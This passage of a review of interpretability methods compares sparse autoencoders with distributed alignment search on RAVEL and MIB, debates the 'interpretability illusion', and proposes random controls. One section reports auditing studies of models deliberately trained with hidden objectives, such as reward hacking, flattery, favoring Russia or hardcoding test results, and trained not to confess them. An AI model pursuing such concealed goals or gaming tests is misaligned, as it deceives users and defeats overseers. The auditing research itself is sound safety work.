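3. Train a "student" that may swap only a small number K of the SAE's latents, so that its swaps have the same effect as the teacher's.
4. Divide the student's score by the teacher's to see how much of the effect survives.
5. Repeat with K random latents as a control.

The researchers first checked the method on 16 artificial cases in which they knew the right latents. Even when misleading latents were correlated with the right ones, the method found exactly the right set, while a trained mask and a difference in means failed. This suggests that some low scores for masks over SAE latents may come from how the latents are selected.

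They then applied it to models from the Gemma and Qwen families and found three kinds of result.

| Case | Chosen latents | Random latents | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, at some places in the model | Reproduce the effect | Do not | The SAE has latents for the variable |
| RAVEL attributes | Reproduce much of the effect | Do about as well | The score says little about the latents |
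| Some places in a model with 27 billion parameters | Recover only part of the effect | Not informative | DAS finds the variable, but a few latents can't express it |

The last row shows the clearest case of a variable that a dictionary cannot express in a few latents. But the multiple-choice result shows that SAEs do sometimes contain a benchmark variable.

Without the random control, the RAVEL results would have looked like successes, and the scoring may be part of the reason. On MIB's version of RAVEL, a swap with no effect scores about 50% on the country attribute, and DAS scores 67% at its best layer in Gemma-2. If the study divides the latents' raw accuracy by that of DAS, latents with no effect would recover about three quarters of the DAS score.

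Two measurements of the SAE's decoder, made before training the student, predicted the recovered share well. One is the cosine similarity between the teacher's subspace and the directions of the K best latents. The other is the decoder's stable rank, which measures how many directions the dictionary effectively covers. If σᵢ are the singular values of the decoder matrix, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

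Together they predicted held-out cases with an R² of 0.89. Model size alone had an R² of −2.00, so its squared errors were three times as large as those from always guessing the average. In a companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, the R² was still 0.80 for models left out of the fit entirely. The finding is useful for choosing an SAE with little compute, but it is close to circular as an explanation, because swapping a few latents that point in nearly the same directions as the DAS subspace should have nearly the same effect as swapping the subspace.

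*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides a second random control on RAVEL, this time with whole dictionaries. In Gemma-2 2B, fully trained BatchTopK SAEs had Disentangle scores of 0.72 to 0.74 at the less sparse settings. SAEs whose random decoder directions stayed fixed during training scored 0.57 to 0.62. If a swap with no effect scores 0.5, the SAEs with fixed directions achieved between a third and half of the fully trained SAEs' gain. A version whose directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random start scored 0.78, above the fully trained SAEs. That version is a weaker control, because a vector that has turned 37 degrees can have a component of 0.6 along a newly learned direction.

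## Are the comparisons fair to each method?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) outperforms the other methods in most of these comparisons, but critics question what this shows for two reasons. DAS trains on the same kind of answers that the test scores, so it may do better only because it gets more supervision than the other methods. It can also choose among infinitely many directions, and some of them might change the model's answer through a route the model never uses on its own, which the test would still count as finding the variable.

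### Seeing the answers

DAS is trained on the correct answer to each swap, so a critic could conclude that its lead shows only that labels help and is not evidence against the units a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds.

Comparing supervised with unsupervised methods is partly justified because a researcher who knows the variable and has labelled prompts has no reason to ignore the labels. The benchmarks also test methods on new prompts, so a method can't score well just by memorizing the training answers. Mueller and colleagues present DAS as a skyline for unsupervised methods, not as a direct competitor.

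Access to the answers doesn't guarantee a better result, either. On MIB's indirect object identification (IOI) task, DAS had an error of 2.20 for the subject's position, compared with 2.22 for a mask over neurons and 2.24 for a mask over principal components. DAS had a clearer lead on the subject's name, with an error of 2.08 compared with 2.35 for the neuron mask and 2.33 for the principal component mask.

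A comparison is still only fair if each method gets the same help, and RAVEL and MIB hand out that help differently.

| What to equalize | RAVEL | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Data for choosing SAE latents and principal components | Attribute labels, through a classifier | Counterfactual outputs, through a trained mask |
| Data for training DAS | Counterfactual outputs | Counterfactual outputs |
| Number of dimensions | Several settings per method, compared on development data | Preset for DAS; the mask decides for the other methods |
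| Token positions | Last token of the entity's name | Best of two, except on IOI |
| Held-out material | Unseen entities or unseen templates | New prompts; on IOI, also new names and objects |

Huang and colleagues list the supervision for SAEs and principal component analysis as "None", although they used a classifier trained on labels to choose the coordinates for both. The labels gave both methods some help, but of poor quality. They report that linear classifiers predicted every attribute from layer 7 activations with 99% or 100% accuracy on new templates with familiar entities. On unseen entities, accuracy was 96% for continent, 78% for country, 13% for longitude and 0% for a verb's past tense.

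The zero arises because each of the 986 verbs in the dataset has its own past tense, so the right label for an unseen verb never occurs in training. A classifier treats each value as a separate class and can't predict one that was missing from its training data. A swap avoids this problem because it copies whatever the coordinates hold, and DAS changed the past tense of unseen verbs 92% of the time. Choosing latents with such a classifier probably put the SAE at a disadvantage on attributes with many values.

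MIB's trained masks remove this disadvantage, so its comparison of SAE latents with neurons is fairer than its comparison of either with DAS. MIB and RAVEL differ in too many other ways for their results to show how much the weaker selection lowered the SAE's score in RAVEL.

**Labelled examples and training.** A fair comparison gives every method the same pairs and the same number of training steps, and Muratore and Mathis's rerun of DAS showed how much this matters. Equal computing time would be a strange standard. In RAVEL, an SAE took about 100 seconds for one pass over 100,000 recorded activations, while DAS with 128 dimensions took about 50 seconds for 1,000 pairs, or about 50 times as long per example. But a single SAE can serve every attribute of an entity type, while DAS needs a separate run for each attribute.

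The RAVEL paper gives conflicting accounts of how layers were chosen. The main text reports the highest test score over all layers, but an appendix describes tuning on development data, with layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. Tuning on development data avoids choosing on test data, but a fixed layer could favor whichever method the researchers used to pick it. Layer 16 is also where multi-task DAS isolated the country best.

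Searching many places inflates the best score even if all places are equally accurate. Suppose a method is tested at 32 layers and two token positions, its true accuracy is 60% at all 64 places, and each test uses 1,000 pairs. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the best of 64 independent scores would be about 3.6 points too high on average. With 150 pairs, the excess would be about 9 points. The actual inflation is smaller because real scores come from the same prompts, so they are not independent, and because most layers are truly worse than the best one. It still matters when methods differ by only a few points, and it favors methods with noisier scores.

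Where in the model a method is applied can matter more than which method it is. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a one-dimensional DAS feature for the position variable in GPT-2 small. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0% at any single attention head in layer 8, below 20% at the two most important heads together, and about 70% in the residual stream after that layer.

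RAVEL keeps test entities out of training for the unsupervised methods too, since it trains each SAE on sentences that mention only entities from the training set. MIB uses public autoencoders trained on general text that very likely mentions the test cities. This exposes the autoencoders to the names but not to any labels. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists a public and a private test set for every task except RAVEL, for which it lists a single set of 1,000 prompts. This would make RAVEL scores easier to tune for.

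### Finding a variable or creating one

The other complaint is about what a successful swap proves. In their 2023 paper on subspace swaps, Makelov and colleagues give an example with a tiny network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is causally disconnected. The value h₂ is dormant, meaning it never changes on real inputs but would affect the output if something changed it. The network passes x to the output through h₃.

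The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5.

| Direction swapped | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The slanted direction in the last row works as well as h₃. It picks up the difference between the inputs from h₁, which does not affect the output, and writes part of it into h₂, which does. Neither h₁ nor h₂ works alone. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries x, even though h₃ still has its old value of 1.

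Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Each transformer layer contains a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix called the down-projection maps their activations to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore do not affect later computation. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 hardly contributes to this task, so intervening on a direction there should not change which name the model picks.

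They trained DAS to find one direction for the position variable in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. Their main measure is the share of the model's preference for the right name that a swap removes. This preference, measured as a logit difference, averaged about 3.5. Removing 47% of it leaves about 1.9, so the model would still choose the right name, though less confidently. When a swap removes more than 100%, the model prefers the other name on average. The second number in each cell is the share of prompts on which the prediction changed.

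| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0% | 124% / 55% |
| DAS direction | 47% / 4% | 141% / 75% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 14% / 0.2% | 128% / 63% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% / 0% | 14% / 0.4% |

Later components together read the whole residual stream, so "disconnected" there means the part that can't be read by three attention heads known to use the position signal.

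In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation doesn't help. In the residual stream, the effect remains in both checks. The DAS direction there also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those three heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction in it that changed the model's behavior, with an even stronger effect than before. That direction can't reflect anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions in almost any MLP that sits between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP's hidden neurons respond to the feature, and its down-projection can write in the feature's direction, so a single direction in the MLP can combine the two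 effects.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because even a good feature normally has a disconnected part. The directions in which inputs move a network's activations need not line up with the directions that affect later layers.

They support this with the tiny network itself. Its output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so h₃ splits into a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping only the readable part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the direction that everyone accepts would count as an illusion too.

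But the result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the subspace that the readable part spans, which means scaling that part to length 1. The hidden values then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is exactly 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues expected the scaling to strengthen their objection, but it removes the objection. The slanted direction also passes, since its readable part also points along (0, 2, 1). Without the scaling, both directions fail. This network is too small for the test to tell the good direction from the bad one.

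Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are arbitrary. If we rotate the three hidden values and adjust the weights to match, the slanted direction takes the role of h₃. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because the same rotation there would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components that seem to do different jobs.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also say that an IIA of 4%, in a model that solves 92% of the prompts, looks like a failure to find anything. They have seen values around 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca, a larger model. They also point out that a preference can shrink by half without changing a single answer. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers it to 0.5025, the measured loss of preference is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that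 several components usually send a signal together, so three components that each remove half of the preference would reliably change the answer.

Both points are fair, and who would be misled depends on the measure. A benchmark based on IIA would have scored the MLP direction as a failure, while a study that reported only the logit shift might have presented it as a discovery.

The two groups also disagree about a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT2-XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These swaps often succeeded, and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair fits a trivial algorithm, "return the other prompt's answer", and would probably not work for any other fact. They are right that this experiment doesn't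 test DAS as researchers should use it. But their objection doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, where the test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

For the benchmark rankings, the agreement between the two groups matters more than the dispute. Both found the position variable in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of 70% to 75%, and almost nothing in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything that passes from one layer to the next at a token goes through it. RAVEL compares methods there, as does MIB on every task except IOI, so directions like those found in the MLP are unlikely to explain much of DAS's lead. The dispute matters more for claims, based on DAS, that a particular MLP stores a fact.

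### Non-linear maps and the shared task

DAS can only rotate the activation, and the complaint is much stronger against methods that can also apply non-linear maps. The organizers of the 2025 shared task cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) for the result that non-linear featurizers are expressive enough to locate potentially any feature, including features the model does not have. If the map may be arbitrarily complicated, a high IIA no longer shows that the model uses the variable.

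One team submitted both of the shared task's non-linear extensions of DAS. The simpler one, called "orthogonal", passes the rotated features through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other first passes the activation through a small neural network. The table gives the average IIA over layers for Llama-3.1 8B, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With small network and tanh |
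|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 94 (100) | no entry | 95 (100) |
| Multiple choice, position | 77 (91) | no entry | 81 (94) |
| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | no entry |

The rise from 58 to 70 on country is large, but the organizers asked for more controls before treating it as progress in finding what the model represents. A flexible featurizer might learn the variable during training instead of isolating it, a concern they compare to the memorization problem with powerful probes.

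Some signs suggest that this did not happen. The small network should be far more flexible than tanh alone, yet both scored 70 on country. The tanh version gained nothing on the carry, where a map that could create any variable should have done well. The organizers also describe the small network as active only during training. If the swaps at test time used a linear feature, the tested map would be no more expressive than ordinary DAS, and the result on non-linear maps would not apply to it directly.

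In that case, the gain must come from something else, such as longer training or better tuning. Running ordinary DAS with the team's data, number of training steps and tuning would show how much of the 12 points comes from the non-linear step.

The new method's higher score, 79 at its best layer, also doesn't show that it can separate country from language, because a feature that never separated them could already score 75 or slightly more.

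### Controls that could answer both complaints

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with entirely random weights. Several principal components in several layers correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the usual 5% significance level, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

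A correction for multiple tests removes such weak correlations. Effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network are harder to rule out, so the paper recommends running the whole analysis on systems that can't contain the mechanism being tested for. Together with the other work above, this suggests six controls for localization methods.

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high score would mean |
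|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | Swaps random directions, as many as the method uses | The test is easy, or the subspace is too large |
| Random dictionary | Keeps the SAE's directions at random values | The learned directions add little |
| Shuffled labels | Trains the method on wrong answers | The method can force outputs or memorize them |
| Random component | Gives one component random weights and repeats the search | The method did not find what the component had learned |
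| Untrained model | Repeats everything on a random network | The method produces the result by itself |
| Rival algorithm | Tests an incompatible high-level causal model | The score can't single out one hypothesis |

*The Dead Salmons* points out that a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out a high IIA for another that contradicts it. Testing a rival algorithm addresses this problem. MIB's multiple-choice pairs already test rival variables in this way. For addition, the natural rival to the carry is the tens digit of the answer.

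Random controls for SAEs can randomize either the dictionary or the model, and the two test different claims. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized the dictionary, and its frozen directions kept a third to a half of the trained SAEs' gain on RAVEL. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Dead Salmons*, randomized the model instead and found that SAEs trained on it also had latents that looked interpretable. This undermines the use of interpretable latents as evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts, but it doesn't show that such latents would pass a swap test.

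Not every control suits every method. *The Dead Salmons* suggests rotating the activations at random. If the researcher undoes the rotation before the model continues, this is a good test for neurons, because their axes should matter if neurons are special. It changes nothing for DAS, which already considers every rotation. An untrained model is a poor control for MIB, which drops every pair the model answers wrongly and would have almost no pairs left. Randomizing a single component avoids this problem if the model can do the task without that component, as GPT-2 small could without the MLP in layer 8.

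A comparison that answers both complaints would then go as follows:

1. Give every method the same labelled pairs, for choosing coordinates as well as for training.
2. Let every method try the same number of sizes, settings, layers and token positions, and choose among them on development data.
3. Score the chosen version once, on entities and templates that appear in neither the training nor the development data.
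4. Run the controls in the same way, and repeat the random ones at least 20 times.
5. Report the spread over random seeds and over resampled prompts, not just one number.

The figure of 20 comes from a simple calculation in *The Dead Salmons*. If a method beats all B random runs, the smallest possible p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{B+1}$$

With B = 20 random runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If one of the random runs does as well as the method, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 9.5%.

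The paper describes such controls as needing little compute, and for a method with nothing to train, several of them take a single run of the model. For DAS, every shuffled-label or random-component control requires a new training run. At the speed Huang and colleagues report, training on 10,000 pairs takes a little over eight minutes, so 20 runs take almost three hours for one variable at one layer, and about 89 hours for all 32 layers of Llama2-7B. Choosing the layer on development data makes this manageable because the researcher can run the controls at that layer only, though a control that could pick its own layer might do slightly better. It also keeps the layer search from inflating the final score.

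MIB's track for finding circuits compares every method with random circuits. The causal variable track has no such control among its five baselines, so Muratore and Mathis had to add their random subspace.

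## Which methods help when the variable is not known in advance?

Every comparison so far starts with a variable that someone has already specified. RAVEL comes with 23 named attributes and MIB with a small algorithm for each task, and both supply the answer the model should give after each swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on this information. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they don't know which variables to look for, but RAVEL, MIB and SAEBench give no credit for finding a variable that isn't on their lists.

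### What DAS needs from the researcher

DAS needs an answer from the high-level causal model to compute its loss, and in the procedure Li and colleagues describe, that causal model stays fixed during training. DAS can therefore locate a city's continent, but it won't reveal that the language model also represents whether the city is a capital unless a researcher tests for that variable. Muratore and Mathis's method needs no written algorithm, but the researcher still has to decide what a swap should carry over.

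Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that people can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add. Nobody knows what algorithm to propose for a network that predicts how proteins fold.

### Concepts as answers

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the disappointing and encouraging results for SAEs come from different tasks. The disappointing results come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" The encouraging ones come from tasks where the researcher uses the SAE to find the relevant concept. That concept need not be new to science, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

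Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text, which Movva and colleagues applied to data such as news headlines and the engagement each one received:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are vectors that summarize whole texts.
2. Keep the latents whose activity predicts engagement.
3. Have a language model describe what the headlines that activate each latent have in common.

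Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable latent does less harm here than in detection. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests makes a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to consider protests as a candidate variable. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and check the correlation without the SAE.

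This is evidence about texts, not about a model's computation. The SAE supplies candidate properties, and researchers test whether each one predicts clicks. Researchers have also used SAEs to find differences between the outputs of two models. One such study found that the larger of two OLMo2 models is better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared methods for this task. An improved baseline, in which a language model describes the differences, performed about as well as the SAE method and typically found more abstract differences.

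Peng and colleagues also discuss the results that made researchers pessimistic about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 yes-or-no questions about text, using either Gemma-2 9B's activations or SAE latents computed from them. The latents gave no improvement, even when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. After this study and AxBench, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Both studies supplied the concept in advance, so they provide little evidence about discovery. But Peng and colleagues concede that some researchers believe most of the important problems involve known concepts. If they are right, the team's decision makes sense anyway.

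### Looking for a hidden behavior

In an audit, the model has a property that the investigator doesn't know about. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). Three teams found the objective. This result doesn't show how much each tool contributed, and the experiment can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer.

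In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent so that they could rerun the game with different tools. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Combining two ways of instilling each behavior with two ways of training the model not to confess it gave 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the behavior.

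With only ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a helper model write many text openings, which the audited model continues without the usual chat format. This can expose knowledge that the model has learned to hide when acting as an assistant. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the four kinds of training.

SAEs did help in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use the model's internals.

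In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a relevant clue. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and did not reach the right hypothesis.

The SAE's poor overall result is partly specific to this setup. The autoencoders came from a public release for the original Llama model, so they may have lacked latents for whatever the extra training added. The agent also saw only the latents active on 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a rare behavior. A more capable agent might make better use of noisy clues. Still, the comparison gives no reason to try an SAE before well-organized prompting.

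### Another run, another dictionary

A dictionary is a doubtful guide to a model's variables if training it again produces different latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, cite an overlap as low as 30% between standard SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. They measure agreement by pairing the latents of two dictionaries A and B as favorably as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs:

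$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

Top-k SAEs reached about 0.80 on language model activations, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that high consistency is attainable. They also cite a theorem. If no two different combinations of k latents can produce the same activation, a sufficiently varied dataset determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its latents. The theorem guarantees such a dataset with

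$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

activations, where d is the number of latents. In their artificial example, with 16 latents and 3 active, this is 940,800. A top-k SAE recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97 from only 50,000, so the theorem asks for more than is always necessary. But for 16,384 latents with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem can't explain why real dictionaries agree as much as they do, or promise that they will.

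In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations to see which latents reappear. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

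Removing the stable latents, which reappeared in nearly every run, harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, which indicates that many unstable latents responded to spelling rather than meaning. Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often learn different axes within a shared subspace.

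Their threshold is lenient because a cosine of 0.7 allows two latents to point 46 degrees apart. In the earlier example, the latent that merged continent and language was 45 degrees from each attribute's direction, so it would match either one. A latent can therefore pass this test in every run without isolating the same variable.

Better training makes dictionaries more consistent. An SAE's encoder estimates the latents' strengths in a single step. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, instead solve a small optimization problem for every activation, both to find the strengths and to update the dictionary. On artificial activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 true directions, all equally common, a top-k SAE matched the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. The new method recovered the directions almost perfectly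 in all 16 settings, including ones in which some directions were much rarer than others. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across runs than the average of six SAE designs.

In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed also tended to recover the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning sign in real models, where the true directions are unknown. But a dictionary can be wrong even when every run produces the same one. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) gives the same components every time, apart from their signs, yet its features did no better on RAVEL than leaving the model unchanged.

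Inconsistency between dictionaries matters less when they are used to generate hypotheses. If a researcher checks each hypothesis separately, the inconsistency doesn't make a confirmed hypothesis false. But another run might have suggested different hypotheses, so a variable's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### What unlabelled activations can determine

Locatello and colleagues proved that hidden factors cannot be recovered from arbitrary data without assumptions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask which assumptions or extra data would be enough. Their central term is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. The axes an SAE learns are usually not identifiable, because several sparse dictionaries can achieve about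 the same loss.

Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which train without labels on pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under certain conditions, this provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to their order and scale. The concepts have to vary separately, because if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't tell them apart.

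The same reasoning applies to the city attributes that no supervised method could separate. Paris and Berlin differ in both country and language. To separate the two attributes, an unsupervised method would need pairs like Berlin and Vienna, which differ in country but share a language. Even then, it would succeed only if the language model represents country and language separately.

How much has to be identifiable depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier only needs a representation in which a straight boundary separates the classes. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing a single fact needs the individual coordinates. The subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found reproducible might therefore be good enough for steering even if their individual latents aren't for editing.

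### Searching for subspaces without labels

A method that looks for whole subspaces doesn't have to choose axes within them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) starts from the idea that a variable takes one value at a time. For example, a subject can be Alice or Bob but not both. If the values of one variable share a subspace, and different variables have perpendicular subspaces, the activations should look orderly within each subspace.

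Suppose activations have three dimensions. One variable has three possible values, represented by three directions in the horizontal plane. Another has two, represented by the two directions along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of two vectors, one along a direction from each variable. The points lie on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so each has close neighbors. Projecting them onto a vertical plane instead mixes the two variables and spreads the points over the whole plane.

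The method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), searches for the rotation R that brings each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbor within every subspace:

$$\min_{R}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{dist}\Big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\,\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\Big),\qquad \hat h = Rh$$

Here s indexes the subspaces, n indexes the activations, and n\* is the nearest neighbor of activation n within subspace s. The number and size of the subspaces are also unknown, so NDM starts with many small ones and merges any two that share too much information.

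Huang and Hahn tested it on GPT-2 small using five pieces of information that earlier research had located, such as the subject's position in the indirect object task. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effects were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of it. Larger subspaces can be expected to have larger effects, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance. The table averages the five tests.

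| Subspaces | Raw effect | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE latents | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

NDM's lead over the SAE clusters comes entirely from the two adjusted measures. The setup probably also favors NDM, because the table shows its best settings and the other methods had to use NDM's subspace sizes. A concentrated effect also doesn't show that a subspace isolates one variable, since two variables could share the subspace.

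A second experiment comes closer to testing isolation. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize Planck won. The model answered from the prompt about 60% of the time. They then tested two subspaces that NDM had found without any information about the task. Swapping in the 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had no stored knowledge, made it answer from the prompt every time. Swapping in the same subspace from a prompt that broke only the link to the false statement did not change how often the model gave the stored answer. The other subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt.

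NDM's assumptions would cause problems on RAVEL. A city's country determines its continent, so the two variables share a lot of information and NDM would probably merge their subspaces. Multi-task DAS can partly separate them. NDM also started from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, which may be too coarse for a variable with two or three values.

NDM finds places for variables but not the algorithm that connects them. Saulus and colleagues try to learn the algorithm as well. They assume that many low-level units have the same causes and effects, so a few hidden factors can summarize which units influence which. For 1,000 units and three factors, this replaces a table of a million possible connections with two tables of 3,000 entries. They prove that the factors form a valid high-level causal model. The data can determine which units belong to each factor if every factor has some units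 that influence only that factor and others influenced only by that factor. They tested the method on simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic, so its value for language models is unknown.

### HyperDAS

Given a written description of an attribute, HyperDAS finds the tokens to swap, which researchers using DAS must choose themselves. But someone still has to name the attribute and supply counterfactual answers for training, so HyperDAS doesn't discover which variables exist. Its reported scores are for attributes it had trained on, so they don't show whether a description would be enough for a new attribute.

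In middle layers, the method usually selected the entity's name in both prompts. In late layers, it still read from the name in the counterfactual prompt, but in JSON-formatted base prompts it often wrote to punctuation, where researchers had not known attributes were stored. For city names with three tokens, the unrestricted version read from the last token and mostly wrote to the second-to-last.

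A finding from HyperDAS could reflect how the model works or be an artifact of the method. Sun and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushes HyperDAS to match each token with only one other. Without it, the method tended to write the last token of the entity's name into most of the base prompt. This scored about 94% when partial, weighted swaps were allowed, but poorly when each token could be paired with only one other. HyperDAS needs about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one attribute.

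### Proposing a variable and then testing it

An unsupervised method can suggest a variable, and an intervention can then test whether the model uses it. Peng and colleagues give an example from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a close relative of SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and interventions on the model confirmed it.

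The same study suggested an algorithm for addition without a carry. For 36+59, one latent represented a last digit of 5 and another an addition of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to 95. This could help with MIB's addition task, where no method scores well on the carry. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Use the latents to propose a variable, in this case the last digit of the sum.
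2. Write a high-level causal model that contains it.
3. Choose pairs of prompts on which this variable and its rivals predict different answers.
4. Train DAS on some pairs and score it on others, along with the random controls described earlier.

The pair 17+25 and 30+47 would also work. If a feature swapped from the second prompt into the first holds the last digit of the sum, the model should answer 47, which differs from the predictions for the carry, the tens digit and the whole answer. The evidence for a last-digit feature came from a different model, so Gemma-2 or Llama-3.1 may well work differently.

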